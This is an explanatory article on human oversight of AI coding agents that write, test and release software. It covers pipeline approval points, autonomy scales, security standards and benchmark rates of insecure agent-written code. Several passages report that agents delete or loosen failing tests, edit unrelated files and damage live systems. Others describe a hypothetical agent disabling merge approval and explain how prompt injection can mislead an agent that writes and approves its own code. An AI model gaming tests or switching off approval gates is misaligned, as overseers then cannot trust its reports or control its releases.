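# Human oversight of AI-automated software development and release

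## How does software get from an idea to users, and where can a person decide?

Human oversight of AI-automated software development means the ways people keep control over software that AI systems write, test and release. These systems are coding agents, which plan and carry out software tasks by editing files, running commands and calling other tools. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) points out that earlier coding assistants had oversight built in, because they only suggested a line or a function and a programmer had to accept each suggestion. A coding agent can take a written request, change a dozen files, run the tests, fix what fails and, if its owner has given it the access, release the result to users. In that case, nothing technical requires a person to decide anything between the request and the release. People still disagree about whether a responsible person should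 decide anyway, and at which steps.

Many developers already use agents at work. JetBrains, which sells coding tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash agentic AI remains mostly monitored at work* (2026) reports lower daily use, at 37% in April, up from 14% in 2025.

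How much code the agents write is harder to measure. Developers in the JetBrains survey estimated that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, but these are self-reports, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to more than 100%. GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, counts proposed changes instead. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents drafted more than 40% of these changes in September 2026, up from 17% in March. GitHub treats the figure as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. The figure doesn't measure how closely anyone read the changes.

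### One small change, step by step

Take an online shop whose customers keep forgetting their passwords. Somebody asks for a password-reset page.

The first job is to turn that wish into a specification, a description of what the software must do. A usable specification is much more exact than the request. The customer enters an email address, and the shop sends a link that works once and expires after thirty minutes. The page shows the same message whether or not the address belongs to an account, so that strangers can't use the page to find out who shops there.

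A developer then writes the code on a separate copy of the project, so that half-finished work doesn't break anything. The developer also writes automated tests, which are small programs that run the new code and check that it does what it should. One test might request a link, move a simulated clock forward by thirty-one minutes and confirm that the link no longer works. Tests cover only what somebody thought of, so if nobody wrote one for the identical-message rule, the page can break that rule and still pass.

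Next, the developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposed code change that goes through checks before it joins the main code. The tests run again, along with the project's older ones, to check whether the new page has broken the old login. In code review, another developer reads the change and may spot problems the tests missed, such as a link that an attacker could guess. Published standards for secure development also cover this step. Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main code.

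A build turns the merged code into a package that can run. The team installs that package on staging, a test copy of the shop with invented customers, and tries the page out. Deployment then puts the new version into production, the live system that real users and data depend on, often for a small fraction of customers at first. The team then monitors error rates, failed logins and the number of reset emails going out. If something looks wrong, a rollback returns the shop to the previous version. A rollback restores little besides the code. It cannot unsend emails or bring back customer records that the faulty version deleted.

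Engineers call this chain a pipeline, and most of it runs automatically. A gate is a point in the pipeline that a change cannot pass until it meets a stated condition. Software can check some conditions, such as whether tests pass, while others require a person's approval.

### Releasing without approval is older than AI

Long before AI agents wrote code, teams disagreed about whether a person should approve each release. Under continuous delivery, the pipeline keeps every merged change ready to release, and a person triggers the release. Under continuous deployment, passing tests trigger it, so the password-reset page goes live minutes after the merge without anyone's approval. By 2009, engineers at IMVU, an online chat service, were using continuous deployment to release about fifty times a day.

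This was tolerable because people had made their decisions earlier. A person had written the code and, in many teams, a colleague had read it, so at least one person understood the change when it was released. Releases were also small, which made faults easy to trace, and teams could reverse most releases quickly.

So the precedent counts against the idea that every release needs a signature. It is weaker support for a pipeline in which agents write and review everything, because people may also no longer understand a change before it is merged. The changes may be larger than they were, too. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub touch more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. The gap is modest, and the number of files is only a rough guide to how hard a change is to understand or undo.

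### The same change with agents doing every step

The shop's request can also go to agents. One agent expands it into a specification, another writes the code and the tests, and another reviews the pull request. When the tests pass, the pipeline merges, builds and deploys the code. A monitoring agent then reads the error logs. If logins start failing, it rolls the page back or drafts a fix that restarts the pipeline.

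There are five points at which a person could still decide something:

1. Setting the task and its limits. The person states what the page must do and what the agent may touch: the login code and a test database, perhaps, but not the payment system. Engineers call it least privilege when a person or program gets only the access its task needs.
2. Approving single actions. Partway through, the agent asks to run a command that adds a table to the database. Action approval means permitting or refusing that one step.
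3. Approving the merge. The person reads the pull request and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. Google keeps a decision of this kind: the company put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.
4. Approving the release. The code may be fine and the moment wrong, for instance on the busiest shopping day of the year, or before the support staff know that the page exists.
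5. Watching the live system, with the means to stop the agent or roll the change back.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, distinguish action approval from merge approval. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a developer looks at something an agent produced and clicks yes or no. A merge reviewer examines a finished change and can come back to it, whereas someone approving an action has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work, and the effects may never appear in the code. For example, while testing the reset page, an agent might read a file of secret keys or empty the table of real customers, and the pull request it submits afterwards could still be flawless. Agents have already damaged live systems.

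Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, use "harness" for everything that connects a model to a project: its tools, its permissions, the checks on its output, the logs and the points where a person must approve. Configuring the harness is a less visible choice than the five decisions, but it determines which of them anyone can make. If the person who configures it lets the agent run any command without asking, everyone who later uses the set-up loses action approval, including people who never knew there was a choice.

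### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Three terms describe a person's role in a step of the pipeline. With a human in the loop, the step cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, the step does not wait for a person, and nobody is assigned to watch it.

With a human in the loop, the reset page is released only when an engineer presses a button. With a human on the loop, the release starts at once, and an engineer watching a chart of failed logins can halt it. Under full automation, the page goes out with only software to detect a fault and undo the release. The terms make most sense when applied to single steps. A team can have a person in the loop at the merge and on the loop at the release, and calling the whole pipeline "human in the loop" would hide that difference.

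A person on the loop is useful only if they can notice a problem and act before the harm is complete. They may have time if a page slowly drives up the number of failed logins, but not if a command deletes a table in under a second.

Writers do not use these words consistently. Kang proposes three tiers of oversight for regulated companies and illustrates them with an imaginary bank. When an agent changes the threshold for approving credit, a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything and later authorises the deployment. For the customers' money-transfer screen, the agent writes and tests alone and a person approves the deployment. Kang calls this "human-over-the-loop", although by the definitions above the person is in the loop at the release. A new field in an internal log needs no approval, but monitoring alerts a person to anything unusual. The shop's reset page, which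 customers use directly, would probably belong in the same tier as the transfer screen.

In full automation, also called zero-touch engineering, AI systems carry out large parts of analysis, coding, testing, deployment and operation. Mandl and Mandl treat it as a limiting case and doubt that it is realistic as the normal way to develop software, because people still set the goals, judge security and give approval. However, much of their evidence comes from studies of older assistants such as GitHub Copilot, so it describes how people have worked with AI so far and leaves fairly open what current agents could do unattended.

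### Five roles for the person

A finer scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and they sort it into five levels by the role left to the user. Graded scales of this sort have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for controlling undersea machines at a distance. Applied to the reset page, the five roles look roughly like this:

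| User's role | Division of work | On the password-reset page |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A developer builds the page and has the agent complete a function |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The developer writes the rules for the link while the agent builds the form |
| Consultant | The agent plans and leads; the user supplies expertise and preferences | The agent asks how long the link should last |
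| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs credentials or wants sign-off on a consequential action | The developer permits the database change and the release |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch | The developer reads in the log that the page is live |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent's ability to work alone is therefore not enough to justify full automation. They accept that the observer's role is sometimes the right one for the user, such as when the material is too complex for the user to follow and intervening may make the result worse, or when the agent works in a sealed test environment where mistakes are contained.

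Feng and colleagues' approver is a weaker safeguard than the name suggests. They worry that users will stop paying attention and approve by reflex, and that agents will fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Their definition of "user" also includes other AI agents, so one agent can be the approver for another's release with no human involved.

When Wu and colleagues tried the five roles in a pilot questionnaire, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. On that scale, 53% of the developers in the main survey gave agents high autonomy in testing and 39% in security and compliance. The kind of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in the answers, while differences between individual developers explained about 28%. How freely an agent acts therefore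 seems to depend more on the developer using it than on the activity, although the sample was small (203 people) and not representative, and the two factors together leave most of the variation unexplained.

The same developers had clearer views about when an agent should stop and check in with them. Sixty-five percent wanted it to do so before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when its instructions were ambiguous. A one-line request for a password-reset page meets both conditions, because the page is security-sensitive and the request is ambiguous about nearly everything that makes it safe.

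## What do secure development standards ask of people?

Published security standards, like developers' own preferences, are a guide to where a person should decide. Customers, card companies and governments hold suppliers to some of these standards. The best-known American one is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of recommended practices from NIST, the US standards institute. Version 1.1, released in February 2022 before coding agents were in wide use, doesn't require a person to read code before release. Some other rules require a second person to review code, although the payment-card industry's rule does so only for companies that review code by hand.

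### The SSDF's four groups of practices

Prepare the Organization (PO) covers getting a company's people, tools and rules ready. Protect the Software (PS) covers guarding code against theft and tampering. Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) covers design, coding, review and testing. Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers flaws found after release that attackers could use. NIST breaks each practice into tasks and gives examples of how to carry them out. Most of the specific instructions about people are in these examples, which are optional.

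The tasks under roles and responsibilities (PO.2) are to define who does what at each stage, train those people and get senior management's commitment. One example is to appoint a leader or team accountable for releasing software to production. For the online shop, that might be the head of engineering, who could fill the role without hearing about the password-reset page. So a company can follow PO.2 and still run a fully automated pipeline, as long as someone is accountable for the whole pipeline.

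Under PS.1, a company stores its code so that only authorised people, tools and services can access it, and a coding agent can be one of those tools. The examples include recording every change against an individual account and having the code's owner, usually a team, approve changes that others make. Owner approval is the closest thing in the SSDF to a merge gate. Under PS.2 and PS.3, the company gives customers a way to check that a release is genuine, often a digital signature, and archives each release with a record of where its components came from. These measures don't check whether the release is any good. For example, a valid signature shows that nobody altered the password-reset page after signing, but the page may still reveal who shops at the site.

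Some of NIST's examples limit human involvement. One, under PO.5, is to minimise direct human access to build services. Another, under PO.4, is to automate decisions about whether software meets its security criteria and to review that automation periodically. People with broad access are a risk as well as a safeguard, so a pipeline in which staff did everything by hand would also fit the framework poorly.

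### Does anyone have to read the code?

PW.7 is the practice on checking code. In its first task, PW.7.1, the organisation decides whether to use code review, code analysis or both. In code review, as NIST defines it, "a person looks directly at the code to find issues". In code analysis, tools look for the issues, "either in a fully automated way or in conjunction with a person". An organisation can therefore meet the task by using tools alone.

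By these definitions, an AI reviewer is a tool and its work is code analysis, even if its comments read like a colleague's. The shop could rely on one under PW.7.1 but couldn't truthfully tell a customer that it does code review as NIST defines it.

The next task, PW.7.2, is to carry out the chosen checks, then record the problems and sort them by urgency. Several of NIST's examples involve people, such as peer review and expert searches for backdoors (hidden ways into a program). In another, automated tools find and fix unsafe practices as code is added, with no mention of a person.

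For testing (PW.8), the organisation likewise decides whether it needs to test the running software and how. It might use fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds the program malformed input, or penetration testing, in which testers behave like attackers. NIST favours automation here because it takes less effort and makes results easier to repeat and trace. NIST (2021) had already recommended automated tests, static code scanning and a search for passwords left in the code. PW.8 does not specify who writes the tests, and this omission matters more when the same agent writes both the code and the tests.

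The "and/or" mattered less in 2022, when a person had usually at least written the code. When a coding agent writes it, the same wording allows the release of code that nobody has read.

Under the RV practices, a company collects reports of flaws after release, investigates the credible ones, and either fixes each flaw or deals with the risk another way, such as by accepting it. NIST's examples include a standing response team, but again the framework doesn't require a person to decide what to do about a flaw. Suppose a customer reports that the reset page shows a different message for unknown addresses. An agent could confirm the flaw in minutes, but leaving it in place for a month means accepting a risk on behalf of the shop's customers, which is as much a business decision as a technical one.

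### What NIST has added since 2022

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published as SP 800-218A, extends the SSDF to AI. It mainly covers building AI models, from gathering data and training to evaluating models and fitting them into other products. Only one sentence addresses code that AI writes. The practices "do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code", on the assumption that all code needs checking before use. An agent's code is therefore subject to the same checks as a person's, with no extra human review, and PW.7.1 still allows those checks to be automatic.

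The supplement calls for a human in the loop at several points, but mostly in weak terms. Booth and colleagues separate recommendations, which an organisation should follow, from considerations, which it should think about. The considerations include human approval of security checks above a chosen level of risk, and making sure that an AI model does not make significant security decisions without a human in the loop. They meant the model under development, but the description is a fairly good fit for an agent that approves merges. For routine scanning and testing of models, they recommend relying mainly on automation and involving a person as needed.

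The SSDF calls for review of a software design by a qualified person who was not involved in the design "and/or" by automated processes. For AI models, Booth and colleagues changed "and/or" to "and", so a person has to take part, and they gave the task high priority. They kept "and/or" for code review.

The SSDF is under revision. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata et al., 2025), a draft published in December 2025, adds two practices. PO.6 covers improving security processes over time. PS.4 covers reliable updates, which are released in stages, can be rolled back, and preferably let customers control when they install them. Customer control would add a human decision after release. For example, a hospital's IT staff could hold back an update that nobody at the supplier had approved. The draft's change log lists no change to PW.7.

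NIST planned to finish version 1.2 of its *Secure Software Development Framework* by 31 March 2026. The framework's project page, updated on 13 April, still gave 1.1 as the final version, and none of the future work it listed concerned coding agents.

In *What NIST should know when updating the SSDF for AI*, Villa argues that the framework rests on assumptions that no longer hold: that tools give the same result every time, that people can read the amount of code produced, and that companies can train the developers. Villa wants review and testing to be mandatory whenever AI writes the code, with AI reviewers supplementing conventional analysis tools but never replacing them. Villa works for Sonar, which sells such tools, so the company would benefit from this recommendation. The point about training seems right regardless. Under PO.2, companies train their staff, whereas an agent is given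 written rules before each task, which is a different activity and can fail in different ways. Villa isn't asking for more human reviewers, because he thinks people cannot keep up with the volume.

### Rules that name a second person

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for showing that nobody has tampered with software on its way to users. Its source track grades how well a project controls changes to its code. At the highest level, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch (a copy of the code, such as the main one, that accepts changes only under set rules). The author of the change can be one of the two. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human and puts authorised automation in a separate category, so an AI reviewer cannot count as either person.

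Under SLSA's review rule, two people must approve the password-reset page if an agent submits it under its own account. If a developer submits the same code under their own name, the developer counts as one of the two, no matter how little of it they have read. The rule exists mainly to stop one person from slipping in a change alone, and two people can satisfy it without reading the code carefully.

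PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, does not always require a person to review code. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, matches PW.7.2 to two of its requirements. Requirement 6.2.3 requires a company to review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release, but the review can be manual, automated or both. Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only if the review is manual, and requires that someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, review the change and that management approve it.

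An AI reviewer would not satisfy 6.2.3.1, which requires review by a second person. It could probably satisfy 6.2.3 as an automated review, in which case 6.2.3.1 would not apply. A separate PCI DSS rule on changes to live systems still requires documented approval by an authorised party, and an assessor would most likely expect that party to be a person. So the shop could drop the human reader more easily than the human approver, which is strange if the approver is relying on somebody having read the code.

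The manual rule has another weakness when agents write code. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task is "someone other than the author" and may review the result. The rule is meant to bring in an independent reviewer, but it would then allow review by the person who asked for the change, wrote the instructions and wants to finish the work.

The US defence department's rule leaves a similar gap. It requires a code review for applications built for the department and derives from a NIST control on manual review. Yet the instructions for assessors in STIG Viewer's *Application Security and Development Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025) allow for reviews that developers conduct with software tools. These tools were presumably meant to be static analysers, which automatically check code for known faulty patterns without running it, but the provision does not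 obviously exclude an AI system.

### Advice written for coding agents

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* makes the clearest demand for a human reader, though it is not binding. It is free guidance from a non-profit group that works on software security. It calls for every AI-written change to have a human owner, and for a developer to review the change, understand it and explicitly approve it before the merge. An AI system's approval is not a substitute. The company should also record who approved each change and which AI tool and model version were used.

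OWASP also wants reviewers to look for edits to files unrelated to the task, which agents often make and which reviewers miss when they are thinking about the task. Agents also get failing tests to pass by deleting them, loosening what they check or writing tests that expect the faulty behaviour, so OWASP wants a person to review every change an agent makes to tests. It also wants people to write the security-critical tests themselves, including those for logins, and this would apply to tests for the password-reset page.

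A single developer can meet most of these requirements, serving as the owner, the approver and the person who gave the agent its task. OWASP asks for designated reviewers only for sensitive files, such as the scripts that control deployment. In that respect its advice is weaker than SLSA's highest level, which specifies how many people must be involved. But OWASP asks more of the approver, who should have understood the change, and that is much harder to verify than a second signature.

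The University of California, Davis gives its developers similar advice, arguing that only a human can fully understand the context of a vulnerability. It makes this argument about static analysis tools, which often flag harmless code. The argument is weaker against current AI reviewers, which can read the surrounding code and explain a finding.

National agencies have focused on agents that exceed their limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, shutting down unwanted activity, and strengthening containment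 before an agent resumes work.

Code review isn't among them, but the agencies' definition of an incident does apply to the development pipeline. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls an operator has set to limit a task or ensure human oversight. If an agent switched off the merge approval to finish the reset page faster, that would probably count as an incident, even if the page had no flaws.

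| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | Would an AI reviewer alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SSDF 1.1 (PW.7) | Nobody by default; customers can write it into contracts | Yes, as code analysis |
| SLSA source track, highest level | Projects that claim the level | No; two people must agree |
| PCI DSS | Organisations that handle card payments, through their contracts | Probably for the review, but not for approving the release |
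| US defence department guide | Developers of the department's applications | Possibly; assessors may accept reviews with software tools |
| OWASP | Nobody | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody | They do not cover code review |

None of the rules in the table that may be mandatory for a company plainly requires a person to read every change. Laws can add other duties, and complying with any of these rules does not settle whether a company is liable for harm.

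### What the rules protect, and what one agent does to it

These rules draw on older security principles: separation of duties, least privilege, independent review and traceability. The principles are a better test of a fully automated pipeline than the rules' exact wording, most of which predates coding agents. They apply, for example, when one agent writes, tests, approves and releases a password-reset page.

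Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. A dishonest programmer who wants to plant a backdoor needs an accomplice, or at least an inattentive colleague. If one agent both writes and approves code, an attacker has to fool only that agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text it reads, perhaps in a bug report, for instructions. If the injection works while the agent is writing the code, the same misled agent then approves it.

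Dividing the steps among several agents helps only if the agents are independent of each other. OWASP warns that an injected instruction can pass from one agent to the next, and advises treating each agent's output as untrusted. Anyone who can edit every agent's instructions can also push through any change alone, so four agents with one administrator provide no more separation than one person doing every step. Giving each agent its own credentials and administrator would restore some of the separation without requiring anyone to approve individual changes.

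Having one agent do all the work also weakens least privilege. Writing the page requires access to the login code and a test database, merging requires permission to change the main code, and releasing requires production credentials. A single agent that does all three has all of these permissions at once, even while it experiments with database commands, when it needs the fewest. OWASP recommends temporary credentials that cover only the current task, and no production credentials in the environment where the agent writes code. A company can follow both recommendations without a human approver, so least privilege is more an argument against giving one agent every permission than against automation.

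Independent review works because the reviewer and the author tend to miss different things. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of changes contain a security flaw and the reviewer misses 30% of those flaws. Then 3% of changes are released with a flaw. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the author and misses 90% of the flaws, 9% of changes are released with one, which is hardly better than the 10% with no review.

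An agent that checks its own work can miss its own misunderstandings. It might decide that telling customers "we don't know this address" is helpful, write the page and a test that expects the message, see the test pass and approve the change. The change has then passed every check, but strangers can use the page to find out who shops there. OWASP says that tests from the agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance. That goes a little far, since such tests can still catch simple mistakes, but they can't catch a misunderstanding that the agent has built into both the code and the tests. Two people can also share a misunderstanding, so the independence of a human review depends on who does it.

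Traceability, the ability to establish later who did what and on whose authority, is the requirement that automation weakens least. Software can log every command an agent runs, in more detail than any developer would write down. How useful the log is depends on whose account the agent uses. If the agent works under a developer's account, the log shows that the developer wrote, tested, approved and released the page, when the developer did none of those things. If the agent has its own account, the log is accurate, but the listed approver is a program that cannot answer for the decision, and the company may have replaced its underlying model by the time anyone asks.

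## How often do AI coding agents write insecure code?

The more often code contains security flaws, the more a reviewer needs to catch. Published rates for AI-written code run from about 6% to about 75%. Most of that range comes from differences in the tasks researchers set and what they count as a flaw, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

The best-known early figure comes from a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues. They tested GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested code as programmers typed, in situations chosen to invite serious weaknesses. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Papers still cite this figure, but it is weak evidence about current agents because the 2021 Copilot couldn't run or test its own code.

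### How the tests work

The most important failure here is code that works but also lets an attacker in, because people using the software normally won't notice anything wrong. To measure it, researchers give an agent an ordinary request that doesn't mention security, then run two hidden sets of tests on the finished code. The functional tests check whether the program works as a customer would use it. The security tests replay a known attack and check whether it succeeds. The code has to pass both sets, because a program that does nothing would pass the security tests.

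*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested six agents this way. In one task, the agent rewrites the part of a Java program that connects storage to a server. The specification gives the command that the program must run, including a file path that users supply, but not how to start it. The agent can write code that puts the path into a line of text and passes that line to the shell, the operating system's command interpreter. A user can then make the server run a second command by typing it after the path and a semicolon. Alternatively, the code can pass the path as a separate item, which the system never treats as a command. Both versions connect the storage correctly and pass all 12 functional tests. Four of the six agents wrote the safe version. The other two wrote the unsafe version, which only the replayed attack exposed.

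The benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public records of software flaws, and five security experts adapted the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. The researchers removed the flawed code from each project and had the agents rewrite it at three scales: just the affected functions (155 missing lines on average), the whole files containing them (1,782 lines), or a larger part of the project, sometimes all of it (4,120 lines). That makes 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

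Every vulnerability came with a known fix, which the researchers used to check the tests. The vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed code had to pass both. The researchers also pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how a program behaves, and dropped any task whose security tests passed this still-vulnerable code.

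### Most of the working code was vulnerable

Each agent had one attempt at each task, at its highest reasoning setting, with no internet access and no person to ask. These are the shares of the 450 tasks:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 67.3% |
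| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 74.9% |

The last column shows the percentage of tasks for which the model's code worked but was vulnerable. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks (401) and code that was both working and secure for 24.7% (111), so the difference is 64.4% (290). If the online shop had merged every change that passed its functional tests, it would have merged all 401, and 72% of them would have contained a vulnerability that somebody already knew how to exploit.

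Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6-Sol by two tasks, which is too few to call either model safer. Kimi-K3 wrote the most working code and the least secure code, so among these six models, the ability to write working code was a poor predictor of security.

The agents were also inconsistent. Even Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of a task for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities (12%). An agent that avoids a flaw when it writes one function may well reintroduce it when it writes the whole file. As the amount of code grew, fewer solutions worked, but the share that both worked and were secure stayed roughly level for most models. GPT-5.6-Sol's share rose from 20.0% on single functions to 30.7% on the largest tasks.

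If a task counts as solved when at least one of the six models secured it, the total rises to 198 tasks, or 44%. No model secured the other 252, and all six secured only 19. Wu, Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that a second model reviewing the first would catch some of its flaws. It might, but reaching 44% would require somebody to pick out the secure version afterwards. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so some of the difference between models could be luck, and six attempts by the same model might have raised the total too.

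### Which flaws the agents avoid

The results vary widely by type of weakness. For all six models together, the shares of attempts that were both working and secure were:

| Type of weakness | What an attacker can do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Read or overwrite memory that the program should protect, or crash it | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Reach files outside the permitted folder, or upload dangerous ones | 24.3% |
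| Injection | Slip commands into what should be plain data | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Send stored data that runs code when the program loads it | 19.0% |
| Access control | Act as another user, or open another user's records | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | Cause damage with malformed or oversized input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server fetch an address or file that it should refuse | 2.4% |
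| Information exposure | Learn something that the program should keep private | 0.7% |

The bottom two rows are based on few cases. The benchmark has eight information-exposure vulnerabilities, which gives 144 attempts across the three scales and six models, and only one attempt succeeded. For server-side request forgery, three of 126 attempts succeeded. These samples are too small for a precise rate, but they strongly suggest near-total failure.

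The password-reset page's message for unknown addresses, which reveals whether an address has an account, belongs in the bottom row. Honest customers would never notice the flaw, and a one-line request for the page wouldn't mention it. Agents may do better on this flaw than on the eight in the benchmark because, unlike most of those, it is a textbook example.

Results by programming language range from 30.0% for C to 10.4% for PHP, mostly because each language's tasks contain different weaknesses. Almost all the C tasks are about memory safety, which the models handle best.

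### Are newer models safer?

On shorter tasks, newer models are clearly safer than older ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, spanning three generations of each of seven model families. It used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short functions covering 31 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public, numbered catalogue of software weaknesses. Like the Last Secure Code Benchmark, CWEval combines functional tests with replayed attacks and doesn't mention security in its requests. Each model attempted each function 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total.

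The study's main measure is the share of a model's code that works but is vulnerable, calculated as the percentage that works minus the percentage that both works and is secure. For OpenAI's main models, this share fell from 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In every family, the newest model wrote more secure code than the first, but no family reached zero. Among the newest main models, the share ranged from 13% to 28%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest.

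Between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of code that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that was both working and secure rose by about as much, to about 66%. Security improved, but the gap between the two shares stayed about the same, so a user who only checks that the code works is about as likely as before to end up with a vulnerable program.

Some weaknesses hardly improved in any model family. One is log injection, in which a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks. An attacker can then write fake entries, which could mislead a team that uses the log to investigate an incident. Other weaknesses became less common and then returned in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs a user's text as a program, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started again. OpenAI's newest models are worse than GPT-4o at preventing reads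 beyond the end of a block of memory. CWEval has only one or two tasks for several of these weaknesses, so each reversal is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general. The reversals are still a good reason to repeat security tests after changing models, as Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also correct an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, who concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. That study found progress in the GPT and Claude families but none in Llama, its only family of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other open-weight families, and all five narrowed their gaps. Smaller, cheaper models were less secure in eight of the nine comparisons where they differed significantly from a larger model in the same family.

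Kadam tested thirteen models in October 2026. The three commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, wrote working and secure code for about 73% to 75% of CWEval tasks. They did so for 56% to 59% of BaxBench tasks, in which a model builds the server side of a web application and testers then attack it. The best open-weight models scored lower on both benchmarks.

The SusVibes results look much more like those of the Last Secure Code Benchmark. SusVibes takes its tasks from changes that fixed vulnerabilities in real Python projects, and the agent works inside the whole project. Every leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. So the same generation of models fails to secure about a quarter of the CWEval tasks and writes working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

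In Kadam's results, models that did better in programming contests also wrote more secure code, with correlations of 0.95 for CWEval and 0.97 for BaxBench. Ability probably explains much of the difference in security across a wide range of models, but much less among models of similar ability. That would reconcile Kadam's results with Kimi-K3's result, because Kadam's thirteen models range from fairly weak to very strong, whereas five of the six agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark got 87% to 91% of the tasks working.

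Veracode's results show less progress. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports that the average security pass rate across more than 100 models is 56% and hasn't changed. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) reports a 55% pass rate in the first round of testing. GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven models added in July, at 68%, but the previous year's leader scored 72%. Veracode sells tools that scan code for flaws, so it gains from alarming results, but it ran the same kind of test each time.

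Veracode's average could stay flat even if models are improving, because it covers whatever models Veracode includes, and a steady supply of new and weaker ones can hold it down. Santos de Moura and colleagues instead compare each model with its own predecessors. It is also unclear which models Veracode's average covers. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no mixture of the two gives 56%, so the headline figure presumably covers a different set. The fall in the top score is harder to reconcile with improving models. Veracode also tested models without the tools and repeated attempts of a coding agent. The Next Web reports the security rate alongside the share of code that compiles, which is a much easier standard than passing functional tests.

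### Why the figures differ so much

Two of these studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. On CWEval, 13% of its code worked but was vulnerable, compared with 64% on the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of this. Wu, Ge and colleagues ranked the vulnerabilities from public records by the number of files the fix touched, the number of lines it changed and the size of the project, then averaged the three rankings and took the hardest cases in each language. CWEval tasks need only about ten lines of code. CWEval is also older than most of the models now tested on it, so its tasks may have been in some models' training data, which would inflate the newer models' scores. The amount of code alone is a poor explanation, because in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, code for the longer tasks was no less secure than code for the shorter ones.

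The mix of weaknesses tested matters at least as much. In Veracode's tests, the models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection (slipping commands into a database query) and 87% of those on weak cryptography. They passed only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people visit, and 12% of those on log injection. A test split equally between the first two weaknesses would score these models at about 85%, and one split equally between the other two would score them at about 14%. The 56% therefore depends partly on which weaknesses Veracode chose to test.

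The same effect explains why C is the most secure language in the Last Secure Code Benchmark but the least secure in CWEval. The Last Secure Code Benchmark's C tasks are nearly all about memory safety. For CWEval, Santos de Moura and colleagues count memory-safety tasks separately and rank C on other tasks, such as cleaning up text before it goes into a web page. Models are relatively good at memory safety in both studies, and in the CWEval results every model has its lowest rate of vulnerable code on those tasks.

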